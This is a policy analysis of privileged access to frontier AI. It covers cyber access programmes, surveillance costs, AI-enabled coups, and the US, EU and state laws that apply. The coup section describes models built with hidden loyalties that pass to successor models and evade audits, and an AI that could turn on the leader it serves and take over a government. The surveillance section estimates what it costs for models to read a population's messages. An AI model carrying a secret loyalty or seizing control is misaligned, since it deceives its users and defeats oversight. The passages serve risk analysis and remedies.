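OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, relied more on applications than Anthropic's Glasswing, which began with organisations Anthropic had picked. Individuals could prove their identity to get fewer refusals, and companies could request access for a whole team. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered both Trusted Access and a separate product called GPT-5.5 Cyber. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to widen access and relax the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

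RUSI reports that some security researchers don't understand what kind of access the developers have given them. It asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what someone who is denied access can do about it.

Anthropic has since partly addressed this by opening three levels of access to applicants on 6 October, as described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test defences by attacking them, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and allows up to 25. Glasswing's existing members move to this level.

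The criteria are now public, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. But Anthropic still decides who gets access, and it reviews each application for the top level with the US government. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The programmes now resemble several of the schemes in the first table. Glasswing began as a rapid response group, and Defense Access is closer to the scheme for authorised researchers. Since August, business customers have also been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code without using the model directly. SecurityWeek reports that they receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and that a person has to approve each fix. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products. Users of such a product would get an alert or a repair but couldn't ask the model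 to write an attack (TNW, 2026).

### Hospitals, utilities, volunteers and poorer countries

A small hospital can benefit from Glasswing without joining it, because it uses software from Microsoft and other members. But it has to install the fixes, and a hospital with one overworked technician may take months. In the meantime, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, as in the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3. Fast repairs by Glasswing's members could therefore temporarily increase the danger to anyone who is slow to update.

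Many attacks also don't depend on the kind of flaws Glasswing finds. In 2021, criminals got into Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, through a remote-access account that needed only a password. Local utilities often have similar weaknesses, along with old control equipment that they can't easily change. They would gain more from having someone check their settings than from access to the best model. A security company that serves hundreds of utilities could use a strong model on their behalf, which is probably the most practical way to reach them.

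Unpaid maintainers of open-source software, by contrast, have plenty of reports but too little time to deal with them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos take two weeks to fix on average, though that figure presumably leaves out flaws that are still waiting. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and added a $35 million fund in August, but its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the fund gives credits for using the company's models. Credits can help a maintainer write and test repairs, but they don't pay for the hours needed to review those repairs. The fund will start with a small number of larger grants, according to Open Source For You, so most small projects will have to wait.

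Poorer countries have had little direct access. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying press reports, names 14 countries in the June expansion. All are friendly to the United States, and India is the only one that isn't rich. Repairs to Linux or Windows protect a bank in Nairobi as much as one in New York, but nobody in Glasswing is likely to examine software custom-built for Kenya's tax office. Attackers can already use AI against such targets. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites a case in which someone used freely available software to direct an AI model that hacked Thailand's finance ministry.

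Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. If the number is 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members were one in a thousand of those who will need them. Cybersecurity Dive points out that Anthropic could never enrol them all by hand. The new application system and the products that contain Mythos should reach many more, but it is too early to tell how many.

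### A model of who gains from release

Commey uses a mathematical model with three groups of users to compare keeping an AI model restricted with releasing it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software.

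If a group finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year, the chance that it has one after *t* years is

1 − e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>,

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61% chance of having an equal model, and the defenders have a 50% chance. Opportunistic attackers have almost none.

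Immediate release raises all these chances to 100%. This removes the adversaries' 11-point advantage over defenders, but it makes the adversaries more likely to have the model than before and gives it to many opportunistic attackers for the first time. Total harm could fall if the defenders make good use of the model, or rise if the new attackers do more damage than the defenders prevent.

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it later. This gives them a real head start only if they finish their repairs before the adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If the defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, the adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ and the public release comes after *T* years, the chance of success is

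μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)*T*</sup>).

The first part is the chance that defenders are faster than adversaries. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

In one of Commey's cases, the defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), the adversaries need three months (λ = 4) and the release comes after one year. The chance of success is 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e<sup>−4.5</sup>), or about 11%. Even if the developer never released the model, the chance would still be about 11% (0.5/4.5). If the defenders could finish in three months on average, the chance would rise to 50%. In this case, spending on faster repairs would protect people far better than keeping the model secret for longer.

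Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders a head start in 31%, restricting the model permanently in 18%, and releasing the weights with minimal safeguards in 7%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities that a policy is best. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, permanent restriction was best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as release with safeguards. Restriction did better when opportunistic attackers could do more damage, and worse when adversaries found substitutes quickly. No one has measured the rates for real groups, so Commey's model can't show which policy is right for Mythos.

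### What members gain over their competitors

CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. As founding members of Glasswing, they could test their own software and learn what the model can do before most competitors had it, and a rival without access has to explain to customers why it wasn't chosen. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic’s Claude Mythos And ‘Project Glasswing’* reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, publicised his company's founding membership while arguing that AI was creating enormous demand for security.

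Members also share working methods with one another, and Anthropic says its discussions with the software industry and governments have shaped how it expanded the programme. A company in the group can therefore influence the rules its competitors will later have to follow.

The October rules let more companies in, but they favour established ones. To get Red Team Access, a testing firm needs proof such as an accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. Without such proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers and recent evidence of its work. A company also needs separate approval for every service or product it wants to build on this access. These checks make it harder for criminals to pose as security firms, but they also keep out honest new firms.

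Developers have a commercial interest in how widely they release a model. Once the free credits ran out, Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of its public model Fable 5. Commey notes that restriction protects a developer's subscription income and keeps its customers dependent on it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Developers can also release too much, if openness wins them users while other people bear the harm from misuse.

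None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI chose members for commercial reasons. The advantage exists even if they chose well, because the companies whose software most needs protecting are often already the largest. It is not known how much business the members have won because of this advantage.

### Is the delay worth its cost?

The best argument for restricting a model is that it gives a few organisations time to make software safer for billions of people. Most of those people never need the model itself, because an update to their phone or browser protects them. Criminals who cannot steal or build a substitute have to work without one. Restriction is also easier to reverse than the release of weights. In April 2026, Anthropic did not have strong enough safeguards to release Mythos publicly.

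The benefit depends on having enough time, and there may not be much. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale, with safeguards, in the same month that Glasswing began. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Glasswing's members had only a few months before Kimi K3, a weaker equivalent that anyone could download, was released in July, though they kept their lead in the most dangerous skills for longer.

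The strongest objection to restricted release is that a private company, with the US government involved at the highest level, decides who may defend themselves with the best tools. Those excluded have no say in the decision but bear much of the risk if it is wrong. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may also help choose trusted partners. Restriction can also weaken security research, because outside researchers know software, languages and local systems that a small group of large companies will never examine, and they can check a developer's claims.

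Earlier restrictions did hinder such work. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, added controls on software for breaking into computers. Happe and colleagues recount that the controls made it harder for researchers to share details of flaws across borders or take part in international programmes that pay for reporting them. After protests, the United States declined to apply the rules as first written, and governments narrowed them to permit ordinary security research.

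Deciding between the two arguments requires knowing how long it takes from a member's first use of the model until most users have installed the repairs, how soon attackers get an equal model, and how often safeguards block legitimate defenders. Counts of flaws found don't measure any of these. Anthropic could provide better evidence when it has more qualified applicants than it can approve at once, as it does now for Red Team Access. It could choose at random who goes first, then compare how quickly the early and late groups repair their systems and how often attackers break in. If early access made little difference, the main argument for choosing a privileged group would be much weaker. If it prevented many attacks, Anthropic would have a stronger reason both to keep the model from attackers and to admit the remaining defenders quickly.

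## What could a government or company do at home with models nobody else has?

A government can use a strong model on its own citizens as well as on foreign networks, and a developer can use one to gain power over its customers, its competitors or the state. A model the public can buy is good enough for a government to read everything it has collected about its people. Seizing power with AI would take far stronger models than today's, and some ways of doing it would work only if nobody else had an equally strong model.

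### When nobody had time to read everything

States have long collected more information than their staff could read. The high cost of human labour was one of the historical limits on state surveillance, according to the legal scholar Gregory Brazeal, whom Schneier cites in *AI and Spying* (2026). Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports, for example, that during the Vietnam War the US Army used about 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

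Computers later made it easy to search for a name, phone number or keyword, but people still had to read the messages to understand them. Language models can do that reading. Just Security explains that older tools mostly linked databases through shared details, such as a phone number. A language model can work on unsorted text. In recent studies, models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and inferred political views the writers had not stated. An analyst could ask a model which people in a huge collection of messages are likely to join a protest.

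### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Suppose a government already holds everything that a million people write to one another in a year. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives a formula for what it costs to have a model read messages, which in its simplest form is

(tokens read × price per token read) + (tokens written × price per token written).

Prices vary about tenfold between classes of model. The other inputs here are assumptions:

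- Each person writes 50 messages a day of 15 words, or about 20 tokens, each. Together they write 274 billion words a year, or 365 billion tokens.
- An analyst reads 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year, which comes to 27 million words, and costs $100,000.
- A model reads each person's messages once a day and writes a 100-token note about them.
- The expensive model costs $50 per million tokens written, which was Fable 5's launch price, and $10 per million tokens read. The cheap model costs a tenth as much for both.

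| Reader | Cost for a year | Cost per person watched |
|---|---|---|
| About 10,100 analysts | $1 billion | $1,000 |
| Expensive model | $5.5 million | $5.50 |
| Cheap model | $550,000 | $0.55 |

At this rate, the cheap model could read the messages of 340 million people, roughly the US population, for about $190 million a year, a job that would take 3.4 million analysts.

The estimate leaves out storage, translation and the staff who check the notes, but the true cost could be several times higher and the model would still be far cheaper. The cost depends more on how much context the model gets. If each day it reread everything a person had written since 1 January, it would read 183 times as much over the year, and the expensive model's bill would rise to about $670 million. An agency could avoid most of the increase by giving the model its own earlier notes instead.

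Video costs much more to analyse. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimated that having people label a month of footage from 100 cameras would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It concluded that most organisations couldn't afford to run AI models on that much data either. A government with plenty of chips has an advantage in analysing video at this scale.

A government doesn't need a secret or unrestricted model to analyze its citizens' written messages. If a commercial model refused an openly repressive request, the government could use a retrained open-weight model instead. A stronger model would understand more slang and hints, but the state's main advantage over its citizens is access to their messages when they have no access to its files.

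The model can also make mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million people are planning violence, and the model flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The government gets a list of nearly 10,100 people, more than 99% of whom are harmless. Police looking for terrorists would struggle to use such a list. A government that wanted to frighten its opponents might not mind the errors, because people who think someone is watching them may censor themselves. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) also mentions this danger.

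### What governments and companies already do

US agencies buy data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week of someone's location records, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Agencies argue that the 2018 ruling doesn't apply to data they buy. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by 100 billion records a day. The Coast Guard has a tool that collects and analyses social media posts, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The FBI buys Americans' data too, and Robins-Early (2026) points out in *How the FBI can conduct mass surveillance*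 that the bureau can watch people on a large scale even without AI.

The government also collects Americans' messages through foreign intelligence programmes. Under a law called Section 702, the NSA had nearly 350,000 foreign targets in 2025, and it also picks up messages from Americans in contact with them. The FBI has searched databases containing these messages for information about Americans millions of times, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The court that supervises the programme called the FBI's rule violations "persistent and widespread". They included searches for people arrested during protests and for political donors. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection continued under earlier court approvals. A separate executive order allows bulk collection abroad without court supervision. In one such programme, the NSA recorded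 nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

Just Security argues that language models would weaken three of the rules that protect Americans in these programmes:

- **Deletion:** agencies should delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official finds that it has intelligence value. A model could write justifications for keeping it faster than any official could check them.
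- **Masking:** intelligence reports replace an American's name with a label, and an analyst has to make a formal request to learn the name. A model could work out who the person is from the other details.
- **Search records:** the system logs an analyst's search when it contains an American's name or email address. A model that searches by meaning can find the same person without anyone typing either.

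These are warnings about what could happen. Any analysis the supervising court has done of AI in the Section 702 programme is classified, so the public can't tell how much of this has already happened. The author works with the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter surveillance laws, but the argument about search records follows from how the software works.

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to run their AI on its classified networks. The Pentagon says the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans. However, it doesn't count bought data or foreign intelligence programmes as mass domestic surveillance, which helps explain why Anthropic wanted a restriction of its own. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the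 memorandum, NSPM-11, replaced a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks on others. NSPM-11 directs agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives little detail on how.

Officials elsewhere are also using AI to search video. *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a European official whose country can now "look for behaviour, not objects". For example, staff can search in ordinary language for a vehicle that has driven past the same place several times.

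Companies hold much of the same material. Google once used the content of people's Gmail messages to choose advertisements, then stopped. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, suspected that it stopped because keywords revealed too little to be useful. He predicted that AI would remove that problem and that advertisers would demand the results. AI makes large numbers of messages easier to read for companies as well as for states.

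### How a small group might seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how a few people, or even one, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Their scenario assumes AI that is better than the best human experts at developing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, which they say is far beyond what existed when they wrote. They identify three things that would make a coup easier.

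**AI could replace people who might refuse to cooperate.** A dictator needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and their ability to refuse protects everyone else. Machines that obey one person would remove that protection. This could happen without an open plan for a coup. As commander-in-chief, a president can plausibly ask for military AI to follow presidential orders. If its designers also train it to follow the law but don't settle which comes first, it may carry out an illegal order. Machines wouldn't have to replace the whole army, because some past coups needed very few troops. In 1967, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

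**Developers could build hidden loyalties into models.** A model with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but secretly favours one person or group. The head of an AI company could have AI researchers build such a loyalty into the next model. Each model could then pass the loyalty on when it helped to train its successor, and the armed forces could eventually buy a model that had it. Researchers have already made simple versions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician. Testers without access to the training data mostly missed the loyalty, but checks of the data could reveal it.

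**A few people could have exclusive access to very capable models.** Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 a leading company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a model with human-level ability. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much computing a human brain does. Whoever controlled these copies could use them to break into military robots, design weapons in secret or find legal ways to weaken courts and elections.

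Only some of these steps depend on an access gap.

| Step | Does it need a better model than others have? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading collected messages | No | The messages and enough chips |
| Replacing soldiers or officials | No | Authority to choose the AI and give it orders |
| Building in a hidden loyalty | No, but a lead makes it easier to hide | Control over training |
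| Hacking military robots | Yes, better than the defenders have | Armed forces that rely on such robots |
| Designing and building weapons in secret | Yes | Factories that need few workers |
| Weakening courts and elections | Helpful, because opponents with equal advice could respond | Political office or influence |

A president could use the same AI as everyone else to replace civil servants with obedient machines. Equal access would do little to prevent this, because the president's power would come from the office. It could do more to prevent someone from hacking an army's computers, because defenders with an equally capable model could find and fix the same flaws first.

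The danger of a short lead depends largely on how fast AI improves. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the first four months after it can do all AI research, even without more chips. If that happened, a company four months ahead would have a very large advantage. METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was much lower, about 1.9 times the earlier speed. At that rate, four months would bring less than eight months' worth of progress, which would be useful but not enough to defeat an army.

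### What could a developer do with an unreleased model?

OpenAI has said it trains some unreleased research models not to refuse unsafe requests. Such models are useful for safety tests, but executives could also ask them for help that customers can't get.

An AI developer could use a model it hasn't released to lobby the government. Suppose a regulator publishes a 200-page draft rule and gives everyone a month to comment. The developer could have 1,000 copies of its newest model look for loopholes, predict each official's objections and write a different argument for every legislator. Lobbying is legal, and the arguments might be good, but the regulator would have no equally capable model to help check them and might not know that the developer had used an unreleased one. The developer could also use the model to study which messages change voters' minds.

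A developer could use its models for profit by trading on financial markets, entering its customers' businesses or looking for weaknesses in a competitor's contracts. Even a small lead could be valuable in such direct competition. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leader could also use its profits to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on rivals or even sabotage their work. In their most extreme scenario, a company with a lasting monopoly grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources, possibly without breaking any law.

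A company can't arrest people or command soldiers, and a government can restrict its sales or break up a monopoly. To gain military power, the company would probably need officials who depended on its models, or a hidden loyalty in models that the armed forces used. A senior official with access to the same model would start with more direct power but might have to rely on the company's staff. Together, the official and the company could do more than either could alone, and both would have a reason to keep quiet.

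### Would courts, elections, leaks and rivals stop it?

Existing checks do work. After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed in 2013 that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress limited and then ended the programme. Courts have strengthened protections for location data, and voters can remove a government that abuses its powers. Opposing parties, rival agencies and journalists have reasons to expose wrongdoing. If several companies have similar models, none can easily overpower the others.

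But many of these checks rely on people inside an organisation knowing what it does. Suppose each person who works on a secret surveillance programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it in a given year. With 10,000 analysts, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If a model does the reading and the programme needs only 50 staff, the chance falls to 0.5%. The real chances are unknown and one person's decision may influence another's, but a leak is less likely when fewer people know about the abuse. Courts can't rule on abuse that nobody brings before them, and voters can't punish abuse they don't know about.

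A government can also get around a check that works, for example by buying data. After the Supreme Court required warrants for location records, agencies could still buy similar information. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop purchases of some sensitive data, but the Senate didn't take it up.

A coup leader might also fail to control the AI. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relied on AI to take power would have to trust it to hand over that power. Davidson and colleagues agree that a model could turn against the person it was supposed to serve. This risk may deter a cautious leader, but if a reckless one went ahead, the AI could take control of the government instead.

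Perhaps the strongest argument against sharing models widely is that it would also help private wrongdoers. A blackmailer could use a model to search stolen emails, and a terrorist group could use a much stronger one to design weapons. Limiting the most dangerous models to a few vetted users would prevent some of this. Davidson and colleagues reply that there are options between giving access to one user and giving it to everyone. Several independent bodies could use a dangerous model, or watch how others use it, without a public release.

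### Possible remedies

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that frontier AI remain available to many parties within and between countries. Davidson and colleagues would vary access by type of ability. They would share planning and strategy models widely, and give models that are good at hacking to defenders first, as in Project Glasswing. They would keep military models restricted but have several government bodies oversee them.

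**Access for several branches of government and for opposing parties** would help most against the use of AI for political strategy. If the president's staff used a model to find a way around the courts, legislators could use an equal one to recognise the plan and respond. Giving access only to Congress might not be enough when the president's party controls it, so the opposition would need its own access and enough computing power to use it. A side running ten copies of a model could not keep up with one running 10,000 when both are searching thousands of laws for loopholes. Sharing would be a poor remedy for surveillance, because giving the opposition everyone's messages would only add another group that could misuse them. Limits on collecting and searching data matter more for surveillance than equal access to models.

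**A ban on hidden loyalties** is easy to justify, since no customer has a legitimate need for a model that secretly serves someone else, but it is harder to enforce. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model, and developers to divide the work between teams so that no one person controls every stage. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the weights right after training to make later tampering visible, but this wouldn't reveal a loyalty already there. Models trained on classified data would need auditors with security clearance who don't answer to the agency that ordered the training.

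**Logs of high-risk use** would let reviewers see what someone had asked a model to do. For surveillance, a log of typed names would miss searches that describe a topic or opinion instead of naming a person, so it should also record the question, the messages the model read and the people it identified. An independent body should hold a copy, because an agency could otherwise delete the evidence. The logs would contain sensitive information and need strict protection. They work best against abuse that builds up over many requests, because a later review would come too late to stop a coup that a single order could start.

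**Giving auditors and courts equally capable models** would help them test what agencies and companies tell them. A judge could have experts rerun a search to check whether it singled out political opponents. The experts should use models from more than one developer, since a model with a hidden loyalty might help conceal it. They would also need access to the data and the right to demand answers, which a better model wouldn't give them. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts about its AI systems from Congress.

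A leader determined to seize power could try to remove any of these protections. Davidson and colleagues think the protections would still help, because some leaders might attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, and because neither a government nor a developer can change a contract between them without the other's agreement. The best time to introduce the protections is before anyone has exclusive access to such powerful models, while leaders don't know whether they or their opponents will get it.

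## Which laws govern privileged access?

Few laws govern who may use a frontier model first or without safeguards. In the United States, the main rules come from two documents that President Trump signed in June 2026. Executive Order 14409 covers models with advanced cyber capabilities, and NSPM-11 covers the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. A president can withdraw either at any time, and neither gives outsiders a right they could enforce in court. European and U.S. state laws are more explicit about what developers must do, but they mostly leave out military and intelligence uses.

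### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for a classified benchmark of cyber ability. They also set the score above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. If it does, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

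The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the cut to 30 because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

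The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This could help some organisations that developers' own programmes have been slow to reach, but the order does not entitle any of them to a model.

The framework exists, but outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has designated any models under it. The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials discussed it privately with developers. They told American companies that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources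 say*. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. By then the large developers had seen it, while open-source developers had largely been left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that even which models it covers was unclear.

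### Can a developer contest the label?

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objects that a developer can't refuse the label even if it declines the programme. The NSA assigns the label using a test that developers can't see or contest. Officials may share results with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without learning why.

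Some of this secrecy is justified. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is highly critical of the order but accepts that a published benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish the kinds of ability that count without publishing the test. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that encryption export rules did this for decades, giving the key lengths that made a product subject to control while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

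Under the order, the label places no formal duty or penalty on a developer. That also makes the label hard to challenge, because American courts normally review an agency's decision only if it has legal consequences, and a label that merely leads to a request may have none.

### Is the arrangement really voluntary?

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Critics on the right and the left think a licensing system has developed anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation (2026), a right-leaning think tank, calls it a de facto "involuntary" system of approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes much the same argument.

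Both rely on events in the weeks after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic on 12 June, and two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. OpenAI described the limited launch as part of its continuing work with the government, and nobody has shown that it feared the same treatment as Anthropic. But any developer that considered refusing such a request would have had Anthropic's example in mind.

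The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that no statute sets the conditions for such action. It thinks Congress may need to give presidents a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in law. But courts can act only if someone sues, and a developer that agrees to an informal request has little to sue over. Export controls are also hard to challenge in court, because Congress has exempted most decisions about them from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

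The choice of partners is also open to abuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use that choice against companies in conflict with the administration, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* in Tom's Hardware. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

### NSPM-11

The executive order gives the government early access to a few dangerous models. NSPM-11, signed three days later, is meant to get ordinary frontier models to security staff faster. Government Executive (2026) links it to a growing view inside the White House that agencies adopt frontier AI too slowly.

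The White House says one aim of the memorandum is "closing the capability gap" between what the public and security staff can use, which amounts to an official admission that security agencies have been behind. Agencies must change their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the newest models from several suppliers. They may customise commercial products that don't suit the work or build their own, and they must start exchanging data and models with one another. The memorandum also promises a "decisive and enduring" advantage over adversaries. Nothing in the published text would require agencies to disclose that they had moved from being behind the public to being well ahead of it.

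Agencies must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Copies on classified networks already largely meet this condition, but a service run by the developer meets it only if the contract or technical set-up removes the developer's ability to switch it off. The memorandum is less clear about models trained to refuse some orders. The supplier of such a model could be seen as able to "prevent use" of it, or the model could count as a product that the government tested and accepted. The rule wouldn't have kept Mythos 5 running for the parts of the NSA that lost it in June, because the White House imposed those limits.

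As far as the law permits, agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They may grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require them to tell Congress. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), its advice to contractors, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new policies to become contract terms.

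NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024. The framework that accompanied NSM-25 banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses every year. The White House argues that NSM-25 burdened agencies with ideological mandates and left them dependent on single suppliers. NSPM-11 still forbids unlawful surveillance and orders officials to write a governance policy with its own reporting requirements. Until that policy is public, outsiders cannot tell whether those requirements are stricter or looser than the old ones. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, as NSM-25 did, so some of the rules on privileged access may be secret.

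### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

Four tasks under NSPM-11 were due after 90 days, on 3 September 2026: a revised directive on autonomous weapons, the governance policy, the classified annex and a roadmap for computing power. Seven more were due after 120 days, on 3 October, including the new purchasing process, partnerships to protect developers from theft and distillation, and standard methods for testing AI.

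It's unclear from the public record how many of these the agencies finished on time. No revised weapons directive seems to have appeared, but the Pentagon could have completed one without publishing it. The annex would be secret in any case. Fortune's September report on ChatGPT Mil and Grok for service members suggests that purchasing has sped up, but an agency can buy a product quickly without rewriting its purchasing process. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing a deadline and doesn't require agencies to announce when they meet one.

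### Europe publishes its powers but exempts the military

The European Union's AI Act sets a public threshold for extra scrutiny, while the NSA's threshold in the United States is secret. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure the developer can calculate in advance. The European Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for access to it, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, whereas the US order creates no right of appeal.

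The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. If a European army bought a version of a commercial model without safeguards, the Commission could examine the public version but would probably have no say over the army's. If the police later used the army's version to investigate ordinary crimes, the Act would apply to that use. The exemption can be defended on the grounds that EU members never gave the Union responsibility for their national security, but it leaves the most privileged users outside Europe's most detailed AI law.

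Much internal deployment also falls outside the Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer that keeps a model for its own research may have few duties until it sells access or builds the model into a service.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. Those security activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention has no court of its own, so a citizen seeking redress would have to rely on other treaties and national law.

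In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled under the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights that Britain's bulk interception of communications lacked adequate safeguards, including independent approval. The court could similarly rule on an intelligence agency's use of AI, but only if someone learned enough about it to bring a case.

### State laws on internal deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal deployment directly. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services,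 every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't see these summaries. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through certain kinds of misuse or failure. A developer that used an unreleased model to lobby legislators or outbid its customers would therefore not normally have to report doing so. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it reveals little about work for security agencies.

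New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Neither state bans developers from keeping a model to themselves or requires them to tell the public that it exists.

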